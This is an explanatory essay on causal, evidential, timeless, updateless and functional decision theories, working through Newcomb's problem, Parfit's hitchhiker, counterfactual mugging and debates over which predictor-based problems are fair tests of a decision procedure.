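# Timeless and updateless decision theory, predictors who punish decision procedures, and whether an agent can be threatened

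## How do causal, evidential, timeless and updateless decision theories treat a predictor?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. Its standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by the probability that it would come about if she did the act, then adds up the results. The phrase "if she did the act" is clear enough for most choices, but it needs careful explanation when somebody has already forecast her choice and acted on the forecast. Philosophers have argued over thought experiments of this kind for more than fifty years. They call the forecaster the predictor or, in much of the recent literature, Omega.

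Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) have long dominated the debate. Under CDT, an agent picks the act with the best causal effects, while under EDT she picks the act that would be the best news to learn she had chosen. A third family of theories developed in the 2000s, mostly outside philosophy departments, on the forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI. It includes timeless decision theory (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online primer, calls the family "logical decision theories". These theories share the idea that an agent should choose as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure (the method by which she reaches a choice) wherever anyone runs or predicts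 it.

An agent who would predictably refuse to pay a blackmailer gives blackmailers no reason to threaten it. But a predictor that can see an agent's decision procedure might punish the agent simply for having the wrong one.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both box A and box B ("two-boxing"). Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in box B if she expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the box.

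| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the prediction matches the choice 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing then yields an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, and two-boxing yields 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) mistakenly gives $999,000 for the evidential agent who one-boxes, but gives the correct figure when it discusses functional decision theory. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher average whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

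A causal decision theorist assigns some probability *p* to box B being full. Her choice cannot change *p*, because the predictor has already acted. One-boxing is therefore worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the value of *p*.

Those who favour one-boxing mostly argue that one-boxers end up rich. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists reply that this is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. They hold this view even if the predictor is infallible, since a one-boxer who gets $1,000,000 would still have got $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. They can also accept that a rational person who foresaw the problem would train herself to one-box, because the training would cause the predictor to fill the box, and still insist that one-boxing is irrational when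 the time comes. This means that the best disposition to have can lead to an act that isn't the best one available, and that an agent can follow CDT perfectly and still have reason to wish she didn't. Philosophers also disagree about whether the problem is a fair test of rationality.

### Three ways to imagine choosing otherwise

Yudkowsky and Soares present the rival theories as variations on one procedure. The agent has a model of the world. For each possible act, she alters a copy of the model to show how things would stand if she did it. She then performs the act whose copy looks best. The theories differ on how she should alter the copy.

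The evidential agent treats the act as a piece of news. She supposes she has learned that she does *a*, and updates everything else she believes in the ordinary way. In symbols, she picks the *a* that maximises

E( V | ACT = *a*, OBS = *x* )

where V is the value of the outcome, E is the expectation and *x* is whatever she has observed so far. Every correlation between her act and the world survives into the imagined scene. In Newcomb's problem, learning that she one-boxes makes it 99% likely that the box is full.

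The causal agent operates on her model instead. She uses a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, sets the act to *a* by hand, and lets the change spread only along the arrows that lead away from it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced an operator for this surgery, written "do", and the causal agent's formula is

E( V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x* ).

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist's choice can't affect what is in box B, so she assumes the same contents whether she imagines taking one box or both.

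EDT earns more than CDT in Newcomb's problem, but it does worse in some other cases. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which protects the throat. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of those who chew die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing helps whether or not one has the gene, but it is also a sign of having it. An evidential agent who conditions on "I chew" therefore concludes that she is probably a carrier, so she chooses not to chew.

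Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence. An agent who notices her own craving already has the bad news, so she learns nothing more from chewing. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this works for the traditional version of the case, which involves smoking, and recommend that philosophers replace that version with a cleaner one. In their case, an agent may take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she nearly always takes the $1, then finding herself taking the $100 is evidence of a cosmic ray. So the evidential agent takes the $1 for fear of the hospital. Her fear is self-confirming, and her choice is hard to defend as sensible.

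So a one-boxer who also chews gum would do better than a follower of either theory. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that no rational agent can be both, because the two problems have the same structure. In each, something already settled determines the big prize, and the agent then decides whether to take a small sure gain. Yudkowsky replies by asking what a causal agent would commit to beforehand. She would gladly accept a binding promise to one-box if it took effect before the predictor looked at her, but she would decline a binding promise to avoid gum, since it wouldn't change her genes. So the two problems differ by her own standards, because one involves a predictor and the other a gene.

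### Dependence without causation

A predictor forms her forecast by working out what the agent will do, whereas a gene does not. To explain why this matters, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too. Their displays agree because both depend on the answer to the same sum, even though neither calculator influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, which holds when two physical systems compute the same function and so both depend on its output. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is in effect computing the same function as the agent. If her model is imperfect, the link is looser but still exists, as it would between calculators that sometimes malfunction. Two calculators that both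 happen to be pink are not linked in this way, because if one had been green, the other would still have been pink.

Yudkowsky argues in a 2010 paper that an ordinary causal graph can't capture all this through a common cause, such as the factory that made both machines. In his example, one calculator is in Mongolia and another is on Neptune, and both are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every part of both and know that they work. You haven't done the multiplication, but a trustworthy source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. On the usual reading of a causal graph, nothing connects the two machines once you know their complete starting states, so you should treat the displays like two separate coin tosses and give a probability of 25% to both showing 669,186. But you would actually say 50%, and you wouldn't pay ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 only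 if the displays disagree.

The displays are connected by your ignorance of a piece of arithmetic, which Yudkowsky represents by adding a node to the graph for the result of the computation, with arrows to both screens. He says the node is a way to keep track of uncertainty and does not imply that numbers physically affect the screens. He then treats the agent's own decision the same way, as the output of a computation that her brain carries out and that a predictor may carry out too. TDT follows almost immediately. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) gives a one-sentence version that begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement".

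FDT is the later and more formal statement of the idea. Nate Soares joined Yudkowsky in writing it up, and they published it in October 2017. Its formula is the causal one with the surgery moved:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmaxₐ E( V | do( F(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a* ) )

*P* is the agent's probability distribution, and *G* is a graph of what depends on what, logically as well as causally. F(*P*, *G*, *x*) is a variable in the agent's own model that stands for the output of this very procedure on these inputs. "Argmaxₐ" means "the *a* that makes the following as large as possible". The agent considers each output the procedure might give, imagines that everything that depends on the output changes to match while all else stays the same, and gives the output whose imagined world is best. The procedure refers to its own output, but this circularity is harmless because an agent can have a variable for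 the answer to a question before knowing the answer.

In Newcomb's problem, setting the output changes both what the agent does and what the predictor's model of her did, so the imagined box is 99% likely to be full if the output is "one-box" and 99% likely to be empty if it is "two-box". The expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000, so she one-boxes. In the gum problem, the gene doesn't depend on the output, so she chews.

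When the agent asks what would happen if she two-boxed, she imagines her procedure giving a different output, which the predictor would have foreseen. People often mistake this for a belief that her choice sends a signal into the past. Another common mistake is to think she should take both boxes because she is obviously a one-boxer and the opaque box is therefore almost certainly full. She agrees that it is almost certainly full, but she does not hold the prediction fixed when she imagines choosing differently. To her, that would be like imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048.

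A procedure that outputs "one-box" on some input does so as a matter of logic, so an agent who imagines it outputting anything else is imagining a logical impossibility. To reason about that impossibility she needs a graph *G*, and no one has a general method for drawing one. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

They also argue that CDT relies on the wrong hypotheticals even when the predictor can't be accused of rewarding irrationality, since he kills everyone. Death, who predicts perfectly, tells a man in Damascus that he will collect him tomorrow. The man can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, but Death will be waiting in whichever city he chooses. An FDT agent sees that he will die either way, so he stays and keeps his money. A causal agent who expects to stay has reason to flee, and once he expects to flee he has reason to stay. Now suppose someone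 offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't foresee, which would give him an even chance of keeping a life he values at $1,000,000. He turns it down because he acts as though Death's location were independent of his own, and so already puts his chance of survival at 50% or better. He does this even though he knows Death will find him, because the hypotheticals he acts on leave that knowledge out. I think this is a stronger objection to CDT than the fact that one-boxers end up richer.

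### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses without knowing what the predictor did, but in a case due to the philosopher Derek Parfit she knows when she chooses. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and pay it to the driver. The driver can't enforce the bargain but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

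Once in the city, a causal agent refuses to pay because she has nothing to gain by it. An evidential agent also refuses, because she is already safe and learning that she was $1,000 poorer would only be bad news. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. If the driver misjudges honest and dishonest passengers equally often, an agent who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and an agent who wouldn't loses $990,000. Either agent would gladly bind herself in advance if she could, but contracts and vows take effort and require her to foresee the problem. An FDT agent pays without having bound herself. In the city, she considers what would follow if her decision procedure refused to pay on arrival, and concludes that the driver would have predicted the refusal and left her in the desert.

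Gary Drescher, whose 2006 book *Good and Real* is an important forerunner of these theories, describes a version of Newcomb's problem with the same structure. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in box B only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing box B full. In his 2009 talk "Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation", Drescher argues that the agent should take box B alone even when the million is in plain view, because if the agent were to take both boxes, box B would not have been full. He admits that this is shockingly counter-intuitive, and many people who would pay the driver would also take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to framing, since cheating someone who saved your life feels worse than outwitting a predictor. If they are right, gratitude rather than decision theory may make paying the driver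 look rational.

### Counterfactual mugging and updateless choice

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, published in March 2009, presents a harder case. In the version Yudkowsky discussed that July in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, Omega, known to be honest, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if Omega predicted that she would hand over $1,000 on heads. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks her for the $1,000.

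Before the toss, an agent who would pay can expect 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 if Omega predicts perfectly, and one who would refuse can expect nothing. After the toss, paying only loses her $1,000. Nesov's original stakes were smaller, $100 against $10,000, which makes the expected gain from paying $4,950. He also stipulated that the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so she had no chance to bind herself, and that she will never meet Omega again.

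Yudkowsky thought the right answer was to pay, but admitted that he had no general theory that gave it. TDT could handle the hitchhiker because the driver's behaviour is a direct function of what the passenger would do, so an agent who imagines refusing to pay must also imagine not being rescued. The coin, however, doesn't depend on anybody's decision. Once the agent has updated on heads, imagining a different output does not bring back the million. Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, but had no good formal way to do so. Later summaries disagree about what TDT implies. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists its answer as undefined, while the Alignment Forum's *updateless decision theory* gives it as refusing to pay. The Alignment Forum's answer better describes the procedure as it stood, and the Wiki's reflects Yudkowsky's unwillingness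 to accept that result.

Wei Dai answered within a month, on 13 August 2009, with *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which set out what became UDT. Dai treats the agent as a program that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program, or one of several candidates, that calls the agent's program at various points. For each possible output, the agent works out how each candidate would run if it returned that output on this input. It weights the candidates by the probabilities it started with and returns the output with the best average. It never removes the worlds that its observations have ruled out.

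Dai uses Nesov's game as an example. The agent begins with $100. If its program would pay on heads, the agent ends with $0 in the heads world and $10,100 in the tails world, an average of $5,050. If its program would refuse, the agent ends with $100 in both. So it pays, because paying averages $4,950 more, the same figure Nesov gives.

The name "updateless" is slightly misleading, because such an agent still uses what it observes. Dai shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red. The best rule, judged from the start, is to give the proportion of red balls among those that remain, which is also what an agent who updated would say. The updateless agent uses its observations to select which part of its plan to carry out, but it still judges the plan from the standpoint it had before making them. Dai's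 first version chose one output at a time, while a later one, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy, which specifies what to do for each possible observation. FDT treats observations the same way. In its formula, the observation *x* determines which output the agent is setting but does not alter the probabilities *P*, so an FDT agent pays Omega too.

LessWrong's *updateless dt* credits Dai and Nesov as co-inventors of updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky acknowledged in August 2009 that they might have solved one of his open problems. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study several versions of the theory to find out when agents would keep their decision-making intact over time.

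The usual argument that paying is rational is that an agent who expected many such offers would change herself into someone who pays, and a good theory shouldn't require that change. Causal and evidential agents would both accept Omega's terms if they heard them before the toss. But the argument applies most directly to an agent who could see the offer coming, and the agent in Nesov's problem could not. She has to give up real money for the benefit of a self who, she now knows, never existed, whereas the hitchhiker who pays has had her life saved.

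The case for paying also depends heavily on the agent's initial beliefs. A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. Suppose an agent must choose her policy before she knows which of the two she will meet. With Nesov's stakes, she should plan to pay Omega only if she puts the chance of No-mega below about 33%. If she thinks No-mega is a fantasy, she should still plan to pay. But an updateless agent must keep taking No-mega into account even after Omega turns up, because she still judges her policy by the odds she gave beforehand, whereas an agent who updates can then ignore No-mega.

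An agent who gives up updating can deal with a wider range of predictors. TDT suits problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent does given the observations she actually has. UDT also covers problems in which the payoff depends on what she would have done had she seen something else. Yudkowsky described a further difficulty in his July post. TDT requires the other party's behaviour to be a function of the agent's own choice, as it is with Omega and the driver. When each party's decision depends on how the other's decision depends on its own, the reasoning runs into a regress, and he did not know how to stop it outside symmetrical cases.

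## When is it fair to reward or punish an agent for what it is predicted to do?

Causal decision theorists have had an answer since the 1970s to the objection that one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, observed that if somebody is very good at predicting behaviour "and rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded". On this view, a two-boxer's small winnings are not evidence that she reasoned badly.

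Much of the case for logical decision theories rests on how well their agents do. Defenders can't claim that these agents do best with every predictor, since anyone can invent a predictor that punishes agents for using those theories. So they have to explain which predictors provide a fair test, and they can't just list the ones their agents do well with.

### Riches for the irrational

The philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer, complained in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million. The box was already empty when they came to choose, so they could only decide whether to take the thousand. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because the money comes before the irrational choice and the choice doesn't cause it.

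Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept this, and concluded with regret that they don't. Suppose the predictor announces that he will now leave a million only for people he expects to choose irrationally by the standards of evidential decision theory. Let *p*₁ be the agent's probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and *p*₂ her probability that it is there if she takes both. For an evidential agent, one-boxing is worth *p*₁ × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p*₂ × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing is therefore irrational if *p*₁ is less than *p*₂ + 0.001. But if it is irrational, the predictor rewards it, so *p*₁ is close to 1 and *p*₂ is close to 0, which makes one-boxing the better choice. Likewise, if two-boxing is irrational, the predictor rewards it, which makes two-boxing the better choice. The two choices can't tie either, because then he would never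 leave the million and two-boxing would be worth $1,000 more.

The new predictor is therefore impossible. If he convincingly promises a large reward for a choice, that choice becomes rational for an evidential agent, so nobody can richly reward what an evidential agent considers irrational, except by surprise. Lewis called the result a standoff. Two-boxers can consistently keep believing that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, but they believe it because they already accept CDT, so it isn't an independent reason to accept CDT.

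The same reasoning protects FDT against any predictor who rewards a choice, since an FDT agent will give whichever output it knows has the highest payoff, but it does not protect FDT against a predictor who rewards people for following some other theory, regardless of what they choose.

The philosopher James Joyce gave the causal theorist's position its best-known form in his 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes at length in *Timeless Decision Theory*. A psychologist correctly predicts that Rachel will take an extra $1,000 and that Irene will refuse it, and so puts $1,000,000 in Irene's account but not in Rachel's. When Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich, Rachel answers that she is the type who takes the money. The psychologist knew this, so $1,000 was the most she was ever going to get. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type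 who refuses. Rachel admits that she does, but denies that this counts against her choice. She envies Irene's options, and if she had them she would take the $1,000 as well. Joyce adds, in a sentence that Arbital quotes, that Rachel can do nothing now to change her type.

Rachel's position is coherent. Yudkowsky's reply begins from how little her wish specifies. She would be content to be anyone who leaves the $1,000 behind, however that person reasons, and doesn't want Irene's genes or way of thinking in particular.

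### Predictors who care how an agent thinks

Yudkowsky concedes that an agent can have good reason to want a different decision procedure even if nothing is wrong with her own. He calls a procedure *reflectively inconsistent* if an agent who uses it wishes she had another. Suppose a superintelligence offers a mother two boxes, A containing $1,000 and B containing $2,000, and will kill her three-year-old daughter unless she chooses by alphabetical order. Taking box A to save the child won't work, because the superintelligence reads the mother's thoughts and will see that she chose the box for its consequences.

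A human in this position may be unable to save the child. An artificial intelligence that could rewrite its own code might do so by adding an exception for that hour of that day, during which it would choose alphabetically without considering the results. Yudkowsky would think less of an agent who could rewrite itself this way and didn't. Any agent who cares about consequences would want to be an alphabetiser here, yet nobody would conclude that alphabetical order is a good way to make decisions.

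An agent's regret or poor results count against her decision procedure only if the problem is fair. Yudkowsky sets aside bad luck and unforeseen disasters, but excluding those cases isn't enough. In the gum problem, people with the dangerous gene can foresee that they will do worse than people without it, though their reasoning is not at fault.

Yudkowsky then considers how a causal theorist might answer the followers of some theory Q, who one-box and get rich. The causal theorist could say that the predictor has decided to punish rational agents, and that it is just as easy to imagine one who punishes Q-agents. Yudkowsky agrees, and describes such a predictor. He inspects an agent before she chooses. If she is a Q-agent, he leaves box B empty because he hates Q-agents, and otherwise he puts a million in it. Q-agents do badly in this game, but all agents, including Q-agents, take both boxes,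 because their choice has no bearing on what the predictor did.

Newcomb's predictor doesn't care how an agent reasons. An agent who takes only box B gets the million, whether she worked out the expected payoffs or picked the option that came first in the alphabet. Arbital illustrates the contrast with two invented villains. Omicron hits causal decision theorists on the head with a sledgehammer regardless of what they choose. Upsilon puts a million in box B only for people who one-box *because* "one-boxing" comes before "two-boxing" in the alphabet. Stating Omicron's rule requires mentioning causal decision theory, and stating Upsilon's requires mentioning alphabetical order, but the rule in Newcomb's problem refers only to the agent's choice of boxes.

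The rows of an ordinary payoff table are choices. Yudkowsky imagines a respected decision theorist offering a table whose rows are theories, with $1,000,000 for Q-theorists and $1,000 for causal decision theorists, as proof that Q is more rational, and the outrage this would cause.

### Decision-determined problems and Gloria

Even if everyone who made the same choice had the same outcome, the outcome may depend on more than the choice. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week. Vaccine B makes people with one genotype ill for a month and people with another ill for only a day. By coincidence, everyone who has ever taken B had the first genotype. Someone who looked only at the records might conclude that the choice of vaccine determines the outcome and that A is better. But someone who knew all the facts, including that she had the second genotype, would be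 foolish to take A.

He therefore defines fairness by the mechanism that produces the outcomes. A problem is *decision-determined* if the only fact about an agent needed to work out what happens to her is what she chooses in the decisions she faces, past or future. He calls these choices her decision-type. In Newcomb's problem, her decision-type affects the outcome twice, once when the predictor decides whether to fill the box and again when she picks. The mechanism can include chance. If the predictor gives one-boxers the million only 90% of the time, two one-boxers may leave with different amounts, but the problem is still decision-determined.

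An *action-determined* problem meets a stricter condition, because its mechanism can depend only on what the agent has already done. Buying a loaf of bread is action-determined, since the shopkeeper hands over the bread once he has the money. Newcomb's problem isn't, because the predictor fills the box before the agent acts. Yudkowsky accepts that no agent can outperform a causal agent on action-determined problems, and he sees the appeal of holding people accountable only for what they have done. But the outcome of a decision-determined problem doesn't depend on how the agent reaches its decision either. A causal theorist who calls only action-determined problems fair therefore needs some other reason for excluding predictions.

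Newcomb's problem, as Nozick published it in 1969, isn't decision-determined, because a footnote specifies that the predictor leaves box B empty if he expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. If one agent takes only box B after careful thought and another does so because her coin came up heads, only the first gets the million. Yudkowsky removes the clause by assuming either that the agent has no coin or that the predictor can foresee how it will land.

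The coin clause also exposes a weakness in the definition. Tossing a coin could count as a third option, alongside taking one box and taking both. The predictor would then be responding to a choice, and the payoff table would need another row. So whether Nozick's version is fair depends on whether tossing the coin is something the agent does or a way of deciding what to do. The definition doesn't settle this, though the answer is obvious for most problems.

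Yudkowsky constructs an agent called Gloria for decision-determined problems, in which each decision-type leads to the same outcome, or the same probabilities of outcomes, for every agent. Gloria knows these outcomes and probabilities, and she chooses the decision-type with the highest expected payoff. If Newcomb's predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and two-boxers average 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000, so Gloria one-boxes.

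No agent can do better than Gloria on average on a decision-determined problem that she fully understands. This is true by construction, and Yudkowsky does not infer from it that she is rational. He gets a more telling result from Reena, a causal agent who can make resolutions that she is certain to keep. Suppose Reena knows that she will face a decision-determined problem, but not which one. Her best resolution is to do whatever Gloria would do, because the resolution will cause predictors who examine her later to expect Gloria's choices. If she may face such problems at any time, she will resolve to act like Gloria in all of them. A causal theorist can still call Gloria irrational, but must then admit that a rational agent who expected these problems would make herself decide as Gloria does.

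To explain why causal agents fall short, Yudkowsky describes a man called Randy, who must press one of two buttons. The brown button gives him $1,000. The orange one gives him $10,000 but cancels a $1,000,000 deposit he is due to receive. Randy knows about the deposit but for some reason can't take it into account while deciding, so he presses the orange button and ends up $991,000 poorer than if he had pressed the brown one. Yudkowsky thinks a causal agent in Newcomb's problem makes the same kind of mistake. She knows that the sort of choice she makes settles what is in the box, but she doesn't let that affect her choice. A causal theorist will object that pressing the orange button causes Randy's loss, whereas taking box A doesn't empty box B. So the example explains what Gloria is doing but gives Rachel no new reason to imitate her.

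### Is it arbitrary to respond to a prediction?

A causal theorist could object to any problem in which a prediction matters. On this view, we make decisions to bring about good results through our actions, and rewarding the decision-making itself is as arbitrary as paying people to believe that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with Parfit's hitchhiker. In his version, a driver spends $20 on food and petrol to bring a stranger out of the desert, and an honest stranger will pay $100 for the ride. The driver has no opinion about rationality and needn't even think of the stranger as a person. He could think of strangers as black boxes, some of which produce $100 when he takes them to town and some of which produce nothing. Since every box costs him money to carry, a selfish driver will try to tell them apart.

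This shows that a predictor can have ordinary motives. But the driver's treatment of the hitchhiker may not be fair by Yudkowsky's definition. Some people blush more than others, and some sincerely but wrongly believe that they will pay, so a driver who reads faces will treat them differently even if they would all do the same thing in town. Yudkowsky admits this, and calls the realistic case "decision-contaminated" rather than decision-determined. Gloria's method applies only if the driver is an ideal predictor.

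The causal theorist might also suggest that the driver goes by reputation, which would give a causal agent a good reason to pay, since paying will cause other drivers to trust her. Yudkowsky accepts this but doubts that reputation fully solves the problem. If Newcomb's problem is repeated five times, a causal agent might one-box in the early rounds so that the predictor will fill the later boxes. But she will take both boxes in the fifth round, since there is nothing left to gain, and a clever predictor knows this. The fifth box will therefore be empty whatever she does in the fourth round, so she has no reason to one-box then either, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. As long as other people's treatment of her depends even slightly on what she is disposed to do, and not only on what she has done, CDT will slightly miscalculate her prospects.

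The hitchhiker case raises another problem for the 2010 definition. Yudkowsky requires that the mechanism refer only to decisions the agent definitely faces at some point. But if the driver leaves the hitchhiker in the desert because she wouldn't pay, she never reaches town and never has to decide whether to pay. Taken literally, the definition excludes this case, even though Yudkowsky uses it to defend the definition.

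### How wide is the fair class?

Later definitions of fairness more readily allow an agent's payoff to depend on decisions she never faces. In *Updateless decision theories*, a short encyclopedia entry from 2016, Yudkowsky treats the difference in scope between TDT and UDT as a difference in which problems are fair to each. Counterfactual mugging is fair to an updateless agent but unfair to a TDT agent who updates, because her payoff can depend on what she would have done after an observation she never made.

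Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class* (2017) addresses the same question for logical decision theories in general. It allows payoffs to depend on an agent's "choices and policies" but not directly on her algorithm. Arbital gives the broadest version for FDT, where a problem can depend on how the agent is disposed to behave in any situation. It describes another class for agents who reason by formal proof, whose payoffs can depend on what others can *prove* about their behaviour. For example, others might cooperate with such an agent only if they can prove that she will cooperate too.

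In their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares use a stricter standard, calling a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They claim that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT on all such problems, provided the agent's beliefs are accurate. They admit they have no formal definition of fairness. Researchers have since looked for one, and for fair problems on which a particular theory fails.

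Their paper also has a good test case for these definitions. A mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and nothing to anyone else. Unlike Omicron and Upsilon, she doesn't ask why they would two-box. But her rule still gives causal agents the million and FDT agents nothing.

| Definition | What the outcome can depend on | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging | Mind reader |
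|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-determined (CDT) | Acts already done | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Decision-determined, in *Timeless Decision Theory* | Choices in decisions the agent actually faces | Fair | Unfair | Fair only if the agent also faces Newcomb's problem |
| TDT with updating | Behaviour given what the agent actually observes | Fair | Unfair | Unfair |
| UDT | Behaviour given anything the agent might observe | Fair | Fair | Fair |
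| FDT, according to Arbital | Any disposition in any situation | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| FDT, according to Yudkowsky and Soares | Behaviour in the dilemma at hand | Fair | Fair if both sides of the coin belong to one dilemma | Unfair |

Suppose first that the agent really will face Newcomb's problem later, that the mind reader is predicting what she will do there, and that both predictors are perfect. If she two-boxes, she gets $1,000,000 from the mind reader and $1,000 from box A. If she one-boxes, she gets only the $1,000,000 in box B. Gloria and a causal agent would each two-box and get $1,000 more than by one-boxing. This is fair, because the mind reader has only added a prize for two-boxing that is slightly larger than its cost.

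If the agent never faces Newcomb's problem, the mind reader is paying her for a choice she will never make. The broad definitions count this as fair, which is awkward for FDT. Suppose an agent initially thinks she has a chance *n* of meeting Newcomb's predictor and a chance *m* of meeting the mind reader instead. A policy of one-boxing is worth *n* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *n* × $1,000 + *m* × $1,000,000. One-boxing is better if *m* is less than 0.999 × *n*. An agent who thinks mind readers are rare enough should therefore plan to one-box, and if she then meets one, she will get nothing while a causal agent gets $1,000,000.

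She made the best bet she could, like an agent who plans to pay Omega and then meets No-mega. But on the broad definitions of fairness, this is a fair problem in which FDT does worse than CDT. Anyone who accepts those definitions can say only that FDT does best on average across every situation the agent might have faced.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the awkward result by ruling out the mind reader. They grant that no decision theory is safe from someone who punishes an agent in one problem for behaving rationally in another. CDT would also do badly if somebody punished everyone who takes the $100 in the cosmic ray problem, but that would not be evidence against CDT.

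The narrower definition is more sensible, but it works only if we can tell where one dilemma ends and another begins. Omega and the mind reader both pay people for what they would do in a situation they aren't in. Treating the two games differently is defensible because the agent in Omega's game might have to decide whether to hand over the money, whereas the mind reader's game gives the agent nothing to decide and so can hardly test how well she makes decisions. But if the mind reader adds a real Newcomb's problem to her game, her payment becomes fair, even though she may be paying the same people for the same disposition.

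### Is the line drawn to suit the theory?

A causal theorist may suspect that these definitions are rigged. Everyone who follows CDT takes both boxes, so a predictor who penalises two-boxers penalises every causal agent. We usually identify a decision procedure by the choices it leads to. If Omicron is unfair because he attacks people for following CDT, it seems strange to call a predictor fair when he withholds a million from people for choosing as CDT requires. Causal agents also can't help following CDT. Arbital adds to the suspicion by matching each theory to a class of problems that its own followers consider fair, and observing that decision theorists tend to call a consideration unfair if their theory doesn't let them take it into account.

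Newcomb's predictor rewards agents for the choice he foresees, whatever procedure produces it, which is a good answer to the claim that he is merely Omicron in disguise. He gives the million to evidential agents and alphabetisers as well as to followers of FDT. He would also pay a causal theorist if he foresaw that she would take one box by mistake, whereas Omicron would hit her with the sledgehammer anyway. One can test for this difference by changing the agent's choice while keeping her procedure the same, or the reverse, and seeing which change affects the outcome. The test doesn't assume that FDT is correct.

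Yudkowsky and Soares reject the defense that causal agents can't help how they decide. They reply that even if agents have no control over which procedure they implement, it doesn't follow that they have no control over what they do. The same defense would also excuse someone whose procedure always leads her to choose $1 over $100, and we would still think it a bad procedure.

Rachel has a better argument than this. She can accept that taking the $1,000 is up to her but deny that the psychologist's prediction is. Arbital replies that Rachel is settling her type as she deliberates, and that she is bound to two-box only because she believes she can't do otherwise. It uses an example from Drescher: when you raise your hand today, you settle that the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to your raising it. In the same sense, Rachel settles what was true of her when the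 psychologist made his prediction. But a causal theorist can grant all this and still say that a rational agent should consider only what her act will cause. Persuading her would take an argument for the wider notion of control, and the definition of a fair problem doesn't contain one.

FDT also makes control harder to defend than necessary, because an agent who imagines choosing differently has to imagine a logical impossibility. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) why she shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. That could easily have been true, since there are possible agents who choose A, even if some of them don't follow FDT. Gloria reasons in much this way when she compares decision-types. This approach also fits the informal definition of fairness, which ignores how an agent arrives at her choice.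 But the agent can then no longer hold fixed her knowledge that she follows FDT while she considers her options.

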